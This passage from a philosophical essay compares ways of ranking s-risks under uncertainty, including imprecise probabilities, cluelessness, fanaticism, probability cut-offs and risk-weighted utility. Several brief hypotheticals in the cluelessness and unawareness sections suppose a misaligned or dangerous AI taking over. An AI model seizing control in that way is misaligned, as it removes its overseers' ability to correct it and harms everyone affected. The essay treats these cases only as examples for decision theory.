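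People's choices also suggest that they treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Mogensen describes an example from Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires fewer than 30 black balls and the second requires more than 30.

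Imprecise probabilities still change with evidence. If new evidence made D ten times as likely on every candidate probability, its range would move to between one in 100 million and one in 1,000. D could still rank anywhere from first to third, so even a lot of successful research might not change the ranking. To settle which scenario ranks first, researchers would need evidence that puts D's whole range above or below one in 100,000.

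The range of probabilities can't be too wide, however. Some Bayesians think that someone with no relevant evidence should use a range from 0 to 1. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that in some cases this makes it impossible to learn from experience. No matter how strong the evidence for a hypothesis is, a starting probability close enough to 0 will stay close to 0, so a range that starts as 0 to 1 will still be 0 to 1 after the evidence comes in.

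### Choosing without an average

If we don't average, we need another way to choose. Suppose four projects cost the same, each would certainly prevent a different one of the four scenarios, and we can fund only one.

Mogensen's paper is mainly about the maximality rule, under which we should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at *every* probability in the range. Whatever D's probability is, preventing C is better than preventing B, and preventing B is better than preventing A. Preventing D is also always better than preventing A, though by only half a unit at the bottom of the range. But preventing D is better than preventing B or C at some probabilities and worse at others, so D can't be ranked against either. We may therefore fund the project against C or the one against D, but not the one against B, because preventing C is always better.

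This is different from a tie. If C and D were tied, a small extra benefit from the project against C would make it the better choice. Under maximality, we would still be free to choose either project even if the one against C prevented another thousand units.

Maximality can also permit options that are never the best. A fifth project might reduce the probabilities of both C and D by 40%. If D has 10,000 expected units, the same as C, this project prevents 8,000, while eliminating either scenario would prevent 10,000. The fifth project isn't the best option at any probability in the range, but maximality permits it because it beats the project against C when D is likely and the project against D when D is unlikely. Under what Mogensen calls the liberal rule, an option is permissible only if it is best on at least one probability in the range, which excludes the fifth project.

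A more cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst admissible case. If we apply this rule to the suffering that would remain after we act, D ranks first, because preventing D leaves at most 10,200.5 units, while preventing C could leave as many as 100,200.5. If we apply it to the amount of good each project does, D ranks third, because preventing D might prevent only a single unit. Mogensen's version compares the expected value of whole outcomes, which corresponds to the first calculation. He thinks such pessimism may be permissible but that rationality surely doesn't require it. In some cases, people following the rule would even pay to avoid free information.

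Finally, we could set aside the effects we can't assess and choose based on the rest, a method known as bracketing. If we can't assess D, C ranks first.

| Way of choosing | Order of the projects |
|---|---|
| Average, with all orders of magnitude equally likely | C, D, B, A |
| Maximality | C, B, A, with D above A but not comparable with B or C |
| Worst case for the suffering that remains | D, C, B, A |
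| Worst case for the good that the project does | C, B, D, A |
| Bracketing D | C, B, A |

Maximality comes closest to describing what we know, but it has two serious problems. The first is that it allows people to turn down a certain gain. Suppose somebody can only say that the probability of rain is between 20% and 80%. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a negative expected value on some probabilities in the range, so maximality allows the person to decline first one and then the other. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses a variant of this argument to conclude that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. Mogensen says that if we accept maximality but consider it irrational to decline both bets, we must deny that a series of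 rational choices is always rational. He adds that the worst-case rule avoids the problem, because somebody who follows it and plans ahead will take both bets.

The other problem is deciding where the range ends. If we lower the top of D's range from one in 10,000 to one in 110,000, C beats D on every remaining probability. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticises maximality because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so an arbitrary decision about where the range ends can determine the result. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* adds that people who can't say where their range ends might as well give up on modelling their beliefs with probabilities. That seems too strong, since a vague range can still be enough to rank C above A. But imprecise probabilities still require an arbitrary choice, about the ends of a range instead of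 a single number.

### Cluelessness

So far each project has affected only its own scenario. Real projects have side effects, and over centuries these may matter more than the intended effects. Philosophers say we are clueless about an action when we can't tell whether it will do more good than harm overall.

Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, the unknown effects are symmetrical. Helping somebody across the road might lead to a dictatorship a century later, as in Greaves's example about existential catastrophes, but not helping them might do so in the same way, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. The actual effects almost certainly won't cancel out, but they do in expectation, so we can ignore them when we decide.

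In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one action to be better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

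Work on s-risks has the same structure. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. A campaign might prevent atrocities against them, but it might also make people more sympathetic to AI systems in general, which could make it easier for a dangerous one to take over.

Suppose that, in the four scenarios, the project against C could raise or lower D's probability by as much as one in 50,000, and that we can't say which is more likely. This side effect could do up to 20,000 units of harm or good, so the project's total effect lies between 10,000 units of harm and 30,000 units of good. Under maximality, we can then no longer say that preventing C is better than doing nothing.

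Bracketing seems to solve this. If we set aside the effect on D, we are left with the 10,000 units that the project prevents by stopping C. DiGiovanni objects that the grouping of effects is arbitrary. If C and D both involve digital minds, we could treat "effects on digital minds" as a single group. We don't know whether its total effect is good or bad, so we would have to set aside all of it, including the benefit we were sure of.

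### Scenarios nobody has thought of

The four scenarios are all known s-risks, which Baumann defines as those we can already conceive of. He allows that each of his three types of s-risk could also have unknown members. Technology might cause suffering as a by-product in some way nobody has foreseen, or future agents might have reasons to hurt others that have never occurred to us. We might also discover that the universe already contains astronomical amounts of natural suffering.

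DiGiovanni calls this problem "unawareness", and he includes outcomes that we can describe only vaguely. "A misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything into paperclips and one in which it leaves 1% of the reachable universe to humans. Suppose the first contains 10 units of suffering and the second 1,000. Given a takeover, the expected amount is 208 units if the first future has a probability of 80%, and 802 if it has a probability of 20%. If the evidence doesn't favour either probability, the magnitude of the takeover scenario is as imprecise as its probability.

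DiGiovanni groups everything we haven't thought of into a catch-all, "every other possibility". We can add this as a row in the table of scenarios, but we have very little evidence for filling it in. If the known scenarios account for a tenth of all expected suffering, the catch-all has about 101,000 units. The known scenarios keep their order, with C still ahead of D. But if preventing C increased the suffering in the catch-all by a tenth, the increase would outweigh the benefit.

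The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that unpredictable good and bad effects cancel out in expectation, as they do in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they are evenly balanced. For example, discovering a new way in which campaigning for digital minds could backfire should change what we expect from the possibilities we haven't discovered, but it is unclear by how much. We also don't discover possibilities at random. People who like to act may think mostly of reasons why their projects will work, and everyone tends to notice ideas that are interesting or that their friends are discussing.

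One commenter saw this as good news, since anyone who knows an estimate is biased can correct it. DiGiovanni answered that we have evidence of biases in several directions and no clear way to add them up.

### The case against best guesses

Many people would accept all this and still make the best guess they can. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues against doing so:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we need to show that it has the higher expected value in a broad sense. We must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher value.
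2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect that the idealised version would rank the first action higher, rank it lower or rank the two equally.
3. We understand the consequences of every pair of actions that coarsely.
4. Therefore, we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

In DiGiovanni's view, what we do can still matter for reasons that don't depend on the total consequences, such as honesty and compassion. But a ranking of s-risks is meant to guide people who care about the total consequences, and if the argument is right, they can't use such a ranking to decide what to do.

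DiGiovanni says we should trust an intuitive guess only if we deeply understand what determines the outcome and have evidence that similar guesses have succeeded before. A doctor may have both, but nobody has either when guessing about a civilisation that has settled space. He adds that people who try to improve the far future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, so they should expect to discover more.

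In his earlier guide to reducing s-risks, DiGiovanni suggested that we could avoid cluelessness by influencing which long-lasting state the world enters in the near future, or by leaving later generations better able to prevent s-risks. He now argues that we can't predict our influence on such a state precisely enough, and that leaving the problem to later generations fails for similar reasons.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise, but they don't think any reasonable range would include probabilities that imply spending $100 on reducing the risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. In his example, research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control could change the probability of a permanent AI takeover by anything from -2 to +1 percentage points.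 He says that he made the numbers up, and that this is the point, because nobody can justify a narrower range. But someone still has to justify including an increase in the range. If the plausible range ran from -2 to -0.1 percentage points, the research would clearly reduce the risk of a takeover, even though we still wouldn't know by how much.

### Is refusing to rank a choice?

An obvious reply to DiGiovanni is that we have to do something. A donor who won't rank C and D still spends the money on one of them, both or something else. Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, argues that every decision, including waiting for more information, is a kind of bet, so we eventually have to "cash out" our uncertainty. DiGiovanni accepts that we must choose but denies that this gives us an impartial reason to choose C or D. If someone has to pick one of two identical doors, their choice doesn't show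 that they thought a prize was more likely to be behind that door.

That answers the argument as stated but gives the donor little help. Honesty and compassion may be reasons not to deceive anyone, or to help people who are suffering now, but they aren't obviously reasons to choose C over D.

The donor could adopt a number anyway. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it can be rational to move from an imprecise belief to a precise one without new evidence, but never the reverse. If they are right, a donor could rationally assign D a probability of one in 50,000, even if the choice is arbitrary. But a second donor could just as rationally choose one in a million, and the two would rank C and D differently.

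Lewis defends best guesses on practical grounds. He thinks people like us make better decisions when we commit to precise estimates and maximise expected value than when we use imprecise ones. Forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, and he thinks judging which actions tend to do more good is a similar challenge. The researcher Carl Shulman likewise says that making probabilities coarser leads to worse predictions and decisions.

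DiGiovanni objects that "better decisions" must mean better on average over some set of problems, and that choosing the set already assumes a precise probability distribution. This seems a little hasty, because we can compare methods on real questions whose answers are now known, without first agreeing on a theory of rationality. His other objection is harder to answer. We have no direct evidence that intuitions about the very far future are better than chance, and we don't know how much weight to give success on questions settled within a few years.

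Even a guess that is better than chance may not be good enough to act on. Suppose D's probability is either one in a billion or one in 10,000. If we wrongly choose to prevent C, we miss the chance to prevent another 90,000 units, whereas if we wrongly choose to prevent D, we lose only about 10,000. So we should choose C only if we are at least 90% sure that D's probability is the lower one. An expert who is right 60% of the time about which scenario is worse would do better to prevent D every time than to follow their own judgment.

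None of this requires us to suspend judgment about everything. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, DiGiovanni argues that we don't understand a problem well enough to trust a best guess when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. By that test, we can't trust a best guess about how C and D rank, since changing the prior is enough to reverse their order. We can still rank C above A, because C has 20,000 times as much expected suffering, and no choice of prior for D affects that. Whether we can also compare the *projects* that work against C and A depends on their side effects and how large we think those could be.

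## Should tiny probabilities, or the worst outcomes, get a weight other than their probability?

Ranking by expected suffering makes no exception for tiny probabilities. Rozas objects that this makes Baumann's case for preventing s-risks fanatical, because preventing an s-risk becomes our foremost priority if it would be bad enough, however improbable it is. Suppose D becomes a million times less likely, with a probability of one in a trillion, while its magnitude grows a hundred million times. D's expected suffering then rises from 1,000 units to 100,000, ten times C's, although D will almost certainly never happen.

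Most people find this very hard to accept, but Rozas doesn't think anyone has found a good alternative to expected value theory that avoids it. His looser definition of s-risks lets people who reject fanaticism work on s-risks that are more likely but less severe.

In the table of four scenarios, someone who dislikes fanaticism might work on B, which has a 10% probability. But C has fifty times as much expected suffering as B, and its probability is 1%, which is high enough that most people would insure against it. Disliking fanaticism may be a reason to set D aside, but it isn't obviously a reason to put B ahead of C.

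### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. A modern variant, Pascal's mugging, uses a finite reward. In the philosopher Petra Kosonen's version, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger promises to use magic to give you an enormous benefit in exchange for your wallet. He will almost certainly keep the wallet and give you nothing. But he can always promise more, so it seems that some promise must be large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

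In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson discuss infinite utilities and extremely low probabilities as separate problems for Pascal's original wager. The four scenarios all have finite magnitudes, so only the problem of extremely low probabilities matters for them.

In his 2017 talk, Daniel denied that the case for working on s-risks is a Pascal's wager, because he thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Baumann's lower bound of one in a thousand is roughly the chance of ten heads in a row with a fair coin. If either of them is right, s-risks as a whole are not like the mugger's promise. But this doesn't show the same for every scenario on the list, and the worst ones may be far less likely than the rest.

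In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis defends acting on much smaller probabilities. He says people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and regard this as ordinary prudence. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers search for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although by his figures the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

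Lewis doesn't claim that this treatment suits every probability. One in ten billion seems reasonably Pascalian to him, and he chose one in a million as a conservative limit above which the worry shouldn't arise. D's probability is exactly at that limit.

One commenter thought that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. They would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new telescope would prevent extinction if good astronomical data supported it. They would heavily discount a more or less made-up probability, especially one attached to a claim of enormous impact, because it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On this view, we can accept the asteroid estimate but should be suspicious of D's, because the evidence about D may support anything from one in a billion to one in 10,000.

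Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters but preferred to account for it in the probability. Someone who finds a scenario outlandish can lower its probability by several orders of magnitude, and should then calculate with the lower number in the usual way. This seems right as long as people make the adjustment. Another commenter described a debate in which one objection lowers a probability from 1% to 0.1%, the next lowers it to 0.01%, and the objector has five more of similar quality but runs out of time. Anyone who can see that the remaining objections would lower the estimate further should lower it at once.

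A third commenter suggested testing whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. His example was an invented s-risk in which goblins torment everyone for an absurdly long time unless people donate most of their income to him. We have no reason to think donating would make the goblins less likely to appear rather than more likely, so we can keep our money without deciding how improbable they are. The test is useful against muggers, but it doesn't justify dismissing D if we have any evidence about what would make D less likely.

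### A small chance of making a difference

People sometimes call work on a danger Pascalian because one person's contribution probably won't matter, even if the danger itself is likely. Suppose a donation lowers C's probability from 1% to 0.999%. C remains about as plausible as before, but the donation has only a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it. A project certain to prevent D would have a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, because that is the probability that D would otherwise happen.

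The donation prevents ten expected units of suffering, and the project against D prevents a thousand. A low chance of success lowers a project's value, as Lewis says, but doesn't justify dismissing it. Many worthwhile activities also have a low chance of success. A single vote almost never decides a large election, and a safety inspector may never find a fault that would have brought down a building.

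*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) distinguishes small probabilities from small *differences* in probability. In a simple version of its example, we can have a certain gain of 1 or a 0.2% chance of gaining 1,000. The gamble has an expected value of 2, so it is better by 1 in expectation. Now suppose we already have a 49.9% chance of gaining 1,000, and we can either add 1 to whatever we get or raise that chance to 50.1%. Raising the chance is again better by 1 in expectation, but here no outcome is improbable.

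Anyone who finds expected value theory fanatical in the first choice will probably find it fanatical in the second, and Tarsney says that nearly all practical cases resemble the second. Nobody who works to prevent human extinction believes that extinction is certain without their help and slightly less than certain with it, and the same is true of s-risks. A rule that deals only with improbable scenarios would therefore not address most of what people dislike about fanaticism.

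Tarsney adds that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make. Wanting to feel sure of having achieved something is a reason to choose another project, but not a reason to think C less important.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The proposal to ignore tiny probabilities goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to Tarsney, it has recently had something of a revival among philosophers. Nicholas J. J. Smith advocated it in 2014. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019, largely as a way to avoid fanaticism, and named it Nicolausian discounting. Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), devotes four of its six chapters to the proposal.

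A cut-off of one in 100,000 removes D from the four scenarios and leaves C, B and A. But if we split C into 2,000 equally likely variants, each has a probability of five in a million, so the cut-off removes C too and B ranks first. We could split A and B in the same way until no scenarios were left to rank.

Lewis gives an everyday version of this problem. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. That is below the cut-off, so someone who applied the cut-off to each crossing would never look. If they crossed a road once a day for 70 years, their risk of serious injury would add up to about 18%.

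Defenders of the idea have better versions. One ignores the least likely outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the cut-off. Another, tail discounting, ignores both the worst and the best outcomes, each up to a certain total probability. It can either remove them or treat them as only as bad or as good as the outcome at the edge of the ignored part. The table shows how much expected suffering each version leaves, with a cut-off of one in 100,000.

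| What we ignore | C as one scenario | C as 2,000 variants | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome below the cut-off | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The least likely outcomes, up to the cut-off in total | 10,000 | 9,995 | 0 |
| The worst outcomes, up to the cut-off in total | 9,991 | 9,991 | 0 |
| The same, but counting them as no worse than the edge | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The second row looks much better than the first, but splitting a scenario can still change the ranking. Suppose D had a probability of 15 in a million. As a single scenario, it would be above the cut-off, and its 15,000 units would rank it ahead of C. If we split it into three equal parts, we would ignore two of them, and the remaining 5,000 units would rank D behind C.

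Tail discounting avoids this, because the worst one in 100,000 futures are the same however we describe them. But for s-risks, it ignores the outcomes that may matter most. Tarsney mentions 0.01% as a possible amount to ignore. If future suffering has a lognormal distribution with a σ of 2, ignoring the worst 0.01% of outcomes removes about 4% of expected suffering. It removes about 24% with a σ of 3 and 61% with a σ of 4.

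Tail discounting also does little to discount small changes in probability. The donation that lowers C's probability from 1% to 0.999% still prevents ten expected units, because nearly all of C lies outside the ignored tail. Someone who considers that donation fanatical would also have to ignore small changes in probability, whatever the starting probability.

Tarsney shows that a general rule of this kind leads to circular preferences. His proof is about improvements, but it works the same way for suffering. Imagine 100,000 equally likely futures, each containing 100,000 units of suffering, and a series of deals. Each deal removes one unit from every future but adds 100,001 units to one of them, a different one each time. A person who ignores changes of one in 100,000 will accept each deal, because it is sure to remove a unit and the harm is too unlikely to count.

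After 100,000 deals, every future has lost 100,000 units of suffering and gained 100,001. The person started with 100,000 units for certain and now has 100,001 for certain, so they are worse off even though each deal looked like an improvement. An expected value maximiser would have refused every deal, since each adds a hundred-thousandth of a unit on average.

These cycles are very long if the cut-off is very low, which makes them easier to accept. Tarsney doesn't completely rule out accepting them, though he considers it a serious drawback. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead have incomplete preferences, which means that in some of these cases they prefer neither the safe option nor the gamble. They can accept many deals and then refuse the last one, because their earlier choices now commit them to preferring what they have.

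A cut-off may not have the practical effect its supporters want. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring very small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that our actions matter mainly because of their effects on the far future. Whether a cut-off would remove s-risks from our priorities depends heavily on which probability we compare with it. Baumann's figure for all s-risks together is 0.001, so a cut-off of one in 100,000 would not exclude them. But if we multiply that figure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that a particular donation helps, the result is one in a million, which is below the cut-off.

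### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) consider whether any theory can avoid both fanaticism and the problems of a cut-off. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, they argue that every theory must accept one of three unattractive consequences.

They begin with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

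If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z), the last ticket must be better than the first. A theory that has this implication is *reckless*, in their terminology. Under such a theory, for any certain benefit and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite benefit at that probability would be worth more. Recklessness is nearly the same as what others call fanaticism.

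A *timid* theory implies that at least one of the trades is not an improvement, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The remaining option is to give up transitivity and say that each trade is an improvement even though the whole series makes things worse.

A similar argument applies to suffering. One year of suffering for certain seems better than ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems better than a hundred years with a slightly lower probability. If we accept every step like this, we must prefer the certain year to an almost negligible chance of a vast amount of suffering. Otherwise, we must say that at some point a tiny increase in the probability of suffering is at least as bad as any increase in its amount.

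Many arguments of this form compare how long a pain lasts with how intense it is, and defenders of lexical views respond that there is a break somewhere between mild discomfort and torment. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such a break is harder to find among probabilities. The structure of well-being is somewhat mysterious, but probabilities run smoothly from one to nearly zero, with no natural line between high and low.

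### What timidity costs

In expected value theory, being timid about suffering amounts to saying that the badness of suffering has a limit. Suppose we measure the badness of a future that contains *M* units as

*M* / (*M* + 1,000).

This rises towards 1 but never reaches it. B, with 2,000 units, has a badness of 0.67, so C and D can't be much worse. When we multiply by probability, B comes first with 0.067, C second with 0.01, and D last with about 0.000001. This gives the priorities that Rozas wanted to allow.

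But the ranking now depends on suffering that nobody can affect. Suppose an unreachable galaxy contains a million units of suffering whatever we do. The future is then already close to the limit, so B's 2,000 units add almost nothing, while C's million units still roughly halve the remaining distance. Preventing C is now about 25 times as valuable as preventing B, although nothing about B or C has changed.

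Beckstead and Thomas count this dependence on remote places and times among the main problems with timid theories, and also argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. They are especially sceptical about limits on how bad an outcome can be. Further years of misery don't seem to become less bad because there have already been many, even if a person gets less from each additional century of happy life.

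An upper limit on value also doesn't guarantee the cautious choices people expect from it. Tarsney considers a person who thinks extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be excellent. With the limit, saving one more life in that excellent future adds very little value. The person may therefore prefer even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

### What recklessness costs

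These drawbacks are the main argument for fanaticism, together with the oddity of refusing a far better prize because of a tiny change in risk. Hayden Wilkinson, who argued that the expected value of the future may be undefined, has also defended fanaticism at length. Tarsney prefers a middle position because he thinks the existing arguments for fanaticism rely on more disputable assumptions than his own argument against a general ban on fanatical preferences.

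Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatical theories conflict with very plausible principles for comparing gambles that can have infinitely many outcomes. They also object that, under these theories, any chance of an infinite benefit outweighs any certain finite one. The same reasoning applied to harms would make a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless torment worse than the certainty of C.

Someone could try to avoid the dispute by giving fanaticism only a small chance of being correct. Beckstead and Thomas warn that this may not work, because anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected value across theories will have to act like a fanatic if they give fanaticism any credence at all. The theory that assigns the largest stakes determines the result, just as the worst scenario can determine a ranking of s-risks.

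*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) rejects the demand for a universal rule. It argues that humans have done without formal decision theory for almost all of their history, and that if it leads to paradoxes when values are huge, we can put it aside without being irrational. This is a fair reply to someone who uses the paradox to demand a wallet. It helps less with comparing C and D, where the values are huge from the start, because we would still need some other way to decide.

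### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

Many people would give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability. *Choosing a future for humanity* illustrates ordinary risk aversion with a choice between two bird reserves. A birdwatcher is certain to see ten new species at the first, but has a 60% chance of seeing twenty and a 40% chance of seeing none at the second. Many people would choose the first, even though the expected number at the second is higher, at twelve, and this doesn't seem unreasonable.

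The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for such choices. Sort the possible outcomes from worst to best and call their utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Then

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(P(at least *u*₂)) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(P(at least *u*₃)) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The calculation starts with the worst outcome as a guaranteed minimum, then adds each possible improvement weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the 60% chance at the second reserve gets a weight of 0.36, so the gamble is worth 7.2 species, which is less than the certain ten.

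To apply this to the four scenarios, let the utility of a future be the negative of its suffering. D is then the worst outcome, and its weight is 1 − *r*(0.999999), where 0.999999 is the probability of avoiding D. The table shows how many units each scenario contributes under two risk-averse functions.

| Scenario | Ordinary expected suffering | *r*(*p*) = *p*² | *r*(*p*) = 1 − √(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
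| A | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| B | 200 | 376 | 463 |
| C | 10,000 | 19,900 | 99,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

With *p*², C and D both get weights of about twice their probabilities, so they keep their order. With the square root, D's weight is √0.000001, or 0.001, which is a thousand times its probability. C's weight is only about ten times its probability, so D moves into first place.

The difference comes from how steeply *r* rises close to 1. The slope of *p*² there is 2, so no scenario can count for more than double its probability. The slope of the other function becomes infinite, so the less likely the worst outcome is, the more the function exaggerates its probability. A higher power of *p* could also make D overtake C, but it would have to be about 1,000. Somebody that averse to risk would value a 99% chance of a million dollars at about $43.

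The square-root function isn't extreme in that way. It values the gamble at the second bird reserve at 7.4 species, almost the same as *p*² does. Two people could agree about every everyday risk and still rank C and D differently, because their attitudes differ only when avoiding disaster is almost certain. So we can't learn which function is right for s-risks from how people choose between bird reserves.

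Rozas cites Buchak's book when he suggests working on likelier, less severe s-risks, but in the table her theory has the opposite effect, giving D at least as much weight relative to C as before. Her theory supports his suggestion only if we apply it to the good a project does instead of to how the future turns out. For a project that would certainly prevent one scenario, the worst result is then that the scenario was never going to happen and the project achieved nothing. With *p*² as the weight, preventing C is worth 100 units, B 20, A 0.25 and D only 0.001, so D comes last. Risk aversion can therefore put D first or last, depending on whether we want to avoid a terrible future or wasted effort.

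### Pettigrew's result about extinction

Giving extra weight to the worst futures may also lead to surprising conclusions about whether it is good for humanity to survive. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, tests this with four futures and measures their value in years of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

| Future | Probability | Value |
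|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The two long extreme futures, one happy and one miserable, each have about ten billion people alive at any time for a billion years. Pettigrew assumes that the happy one is a hundred times more likely, which generously favors people who want humanity to last.

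He then compares doing nothing with supporting either of two imaginary charities. One lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The other works toward a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to how likely they already were. The first charity raises ordinary expected value by about a billion units, and the second lowers it by about a billion.

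Risk aversion can reverse this. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weight of the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion, because it is the best outcome and the formula squares its probability. The weight of the long miserable future doubles to two in ten million. The miserable future then has 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. On this measure, the charity that hastens extinction adds about 18 million units, and the one that delays it subtracts about 18 million.

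Pettigrew expected many readers to treat this as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, such as the claim that a future's value is its total pleasure minus its total pain, or that we should always try to produce the best consequences. He said he remained agnostic about which conclusion to draw. In the later version in *The Monist*, a philosophy journal, he also argued that morality *requires* us to use a risk-averse decision theory.

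He offered two possible reasons for bringing risk aversion into morality. Perhaps people should take the same attitude to risk in moral choices as in private ones, or perhaps the right attitude combines those of everyone the choice affects, giving particular weight to the most cautious. The second idea has some appeal, and Buchak likewise thinks we should avoid risk by default when we choose for others. For example, a guide who doesn't know how the members of their group feel about danger should probably take the safer path.

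However, our choices also determine who will exist. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the same journal, points out that these choices can therefore change which attitudes to risk future people have. So there is no fixed group whose attitudes we could follow. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* adds that nobody has found a way to combine people's risk attitudes that works when the population varies and still respects those attitudes when the population is fixed.

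The reply in *The Monist* also argues that even if strong risk aversion were justified, it wouldn't follow that we should hasten extinction, because it may be better to reduce the dangers of the future directly. Pettigrew's numbers support this. The charity that hastens extinction lowers the probability of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A project that shifted the same probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would add about 20 million units, slightly more than the charity does, without hastening extinction. It would need to reduce the miserable future's probability by only a hundred-thousandth of its original value.

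So risk aversion gives people who want humanity to survive a strong reason to work on s-risks too. Extinction is the risk-averse choice only if the better options are missing, as in Pettigrew's list of three options.

### Who bears the risk, and who benefits?

In Pettigrew's model, a long happy future can make up for some chance of a long miserable one. But the people in the two futures would almost certainly be different. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks this makes gambling on the future especially hard to justify. The victims of the miserable future would never have had a chance of living in the happy one, and nobody can ask for their consent.

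Knutsson draws on the ethics of risk, where it matters who decides to take a risk, who might suffer and who might gain. He imagines a hermit with no family who goes swimming although he could drown. The hermit decides for himself and is the one who enjoys the swim, so there is little to object to. It would be much worse to risk someone else's life to make a fortune.

The kind of benefit matters too. In another of Knutsson's examples, we are driving an injured person to hospital and have to hurry to save them from chronic pain. Hurrying seems right, even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong to drive the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. He calls this second kind of gain a *pure benefit* because it doesn't reduce anything bad. Many gains that look pure also reduce something bad. Entertainment, for example, can relieve boredom.

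Expected value theory can treat the two drives differently if relieving pain is worth more than adding pleasure. But once we set the values, a large enough pleasure would justify the dangerous drive. Knutsson denies that larger gains to others are enough to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent. There are many other things to weigh, and he doesn't claim that imposing such a risk is always wrong.

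Suppose settling another galaxy would create an enormous number of happy lives but raise the probability of D by one in a million, which adds 1,000 expected units of suffering. If the happiness were worth 2,000 units, the plan would be acceptable under expected value theory. On Knutsson's view, the plan has nearly every feature that makes a risk objectionable. The possible harm is extreme, the victims can't agree to it, and the benefit would be pure and go to others. If the decision-makers also want to be part of a grand cosmic project, they would be exposing others to danger partly for their own sake.

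He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or fill the future with happiness should generally choose methods, such as preventing major wars, that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering or at least don't increase it. Reducing s-risks doesn't itself expose anyone to harm for the sake of a pure benefit, so he expects critics to object mainly that the money could do more good elsewhere.

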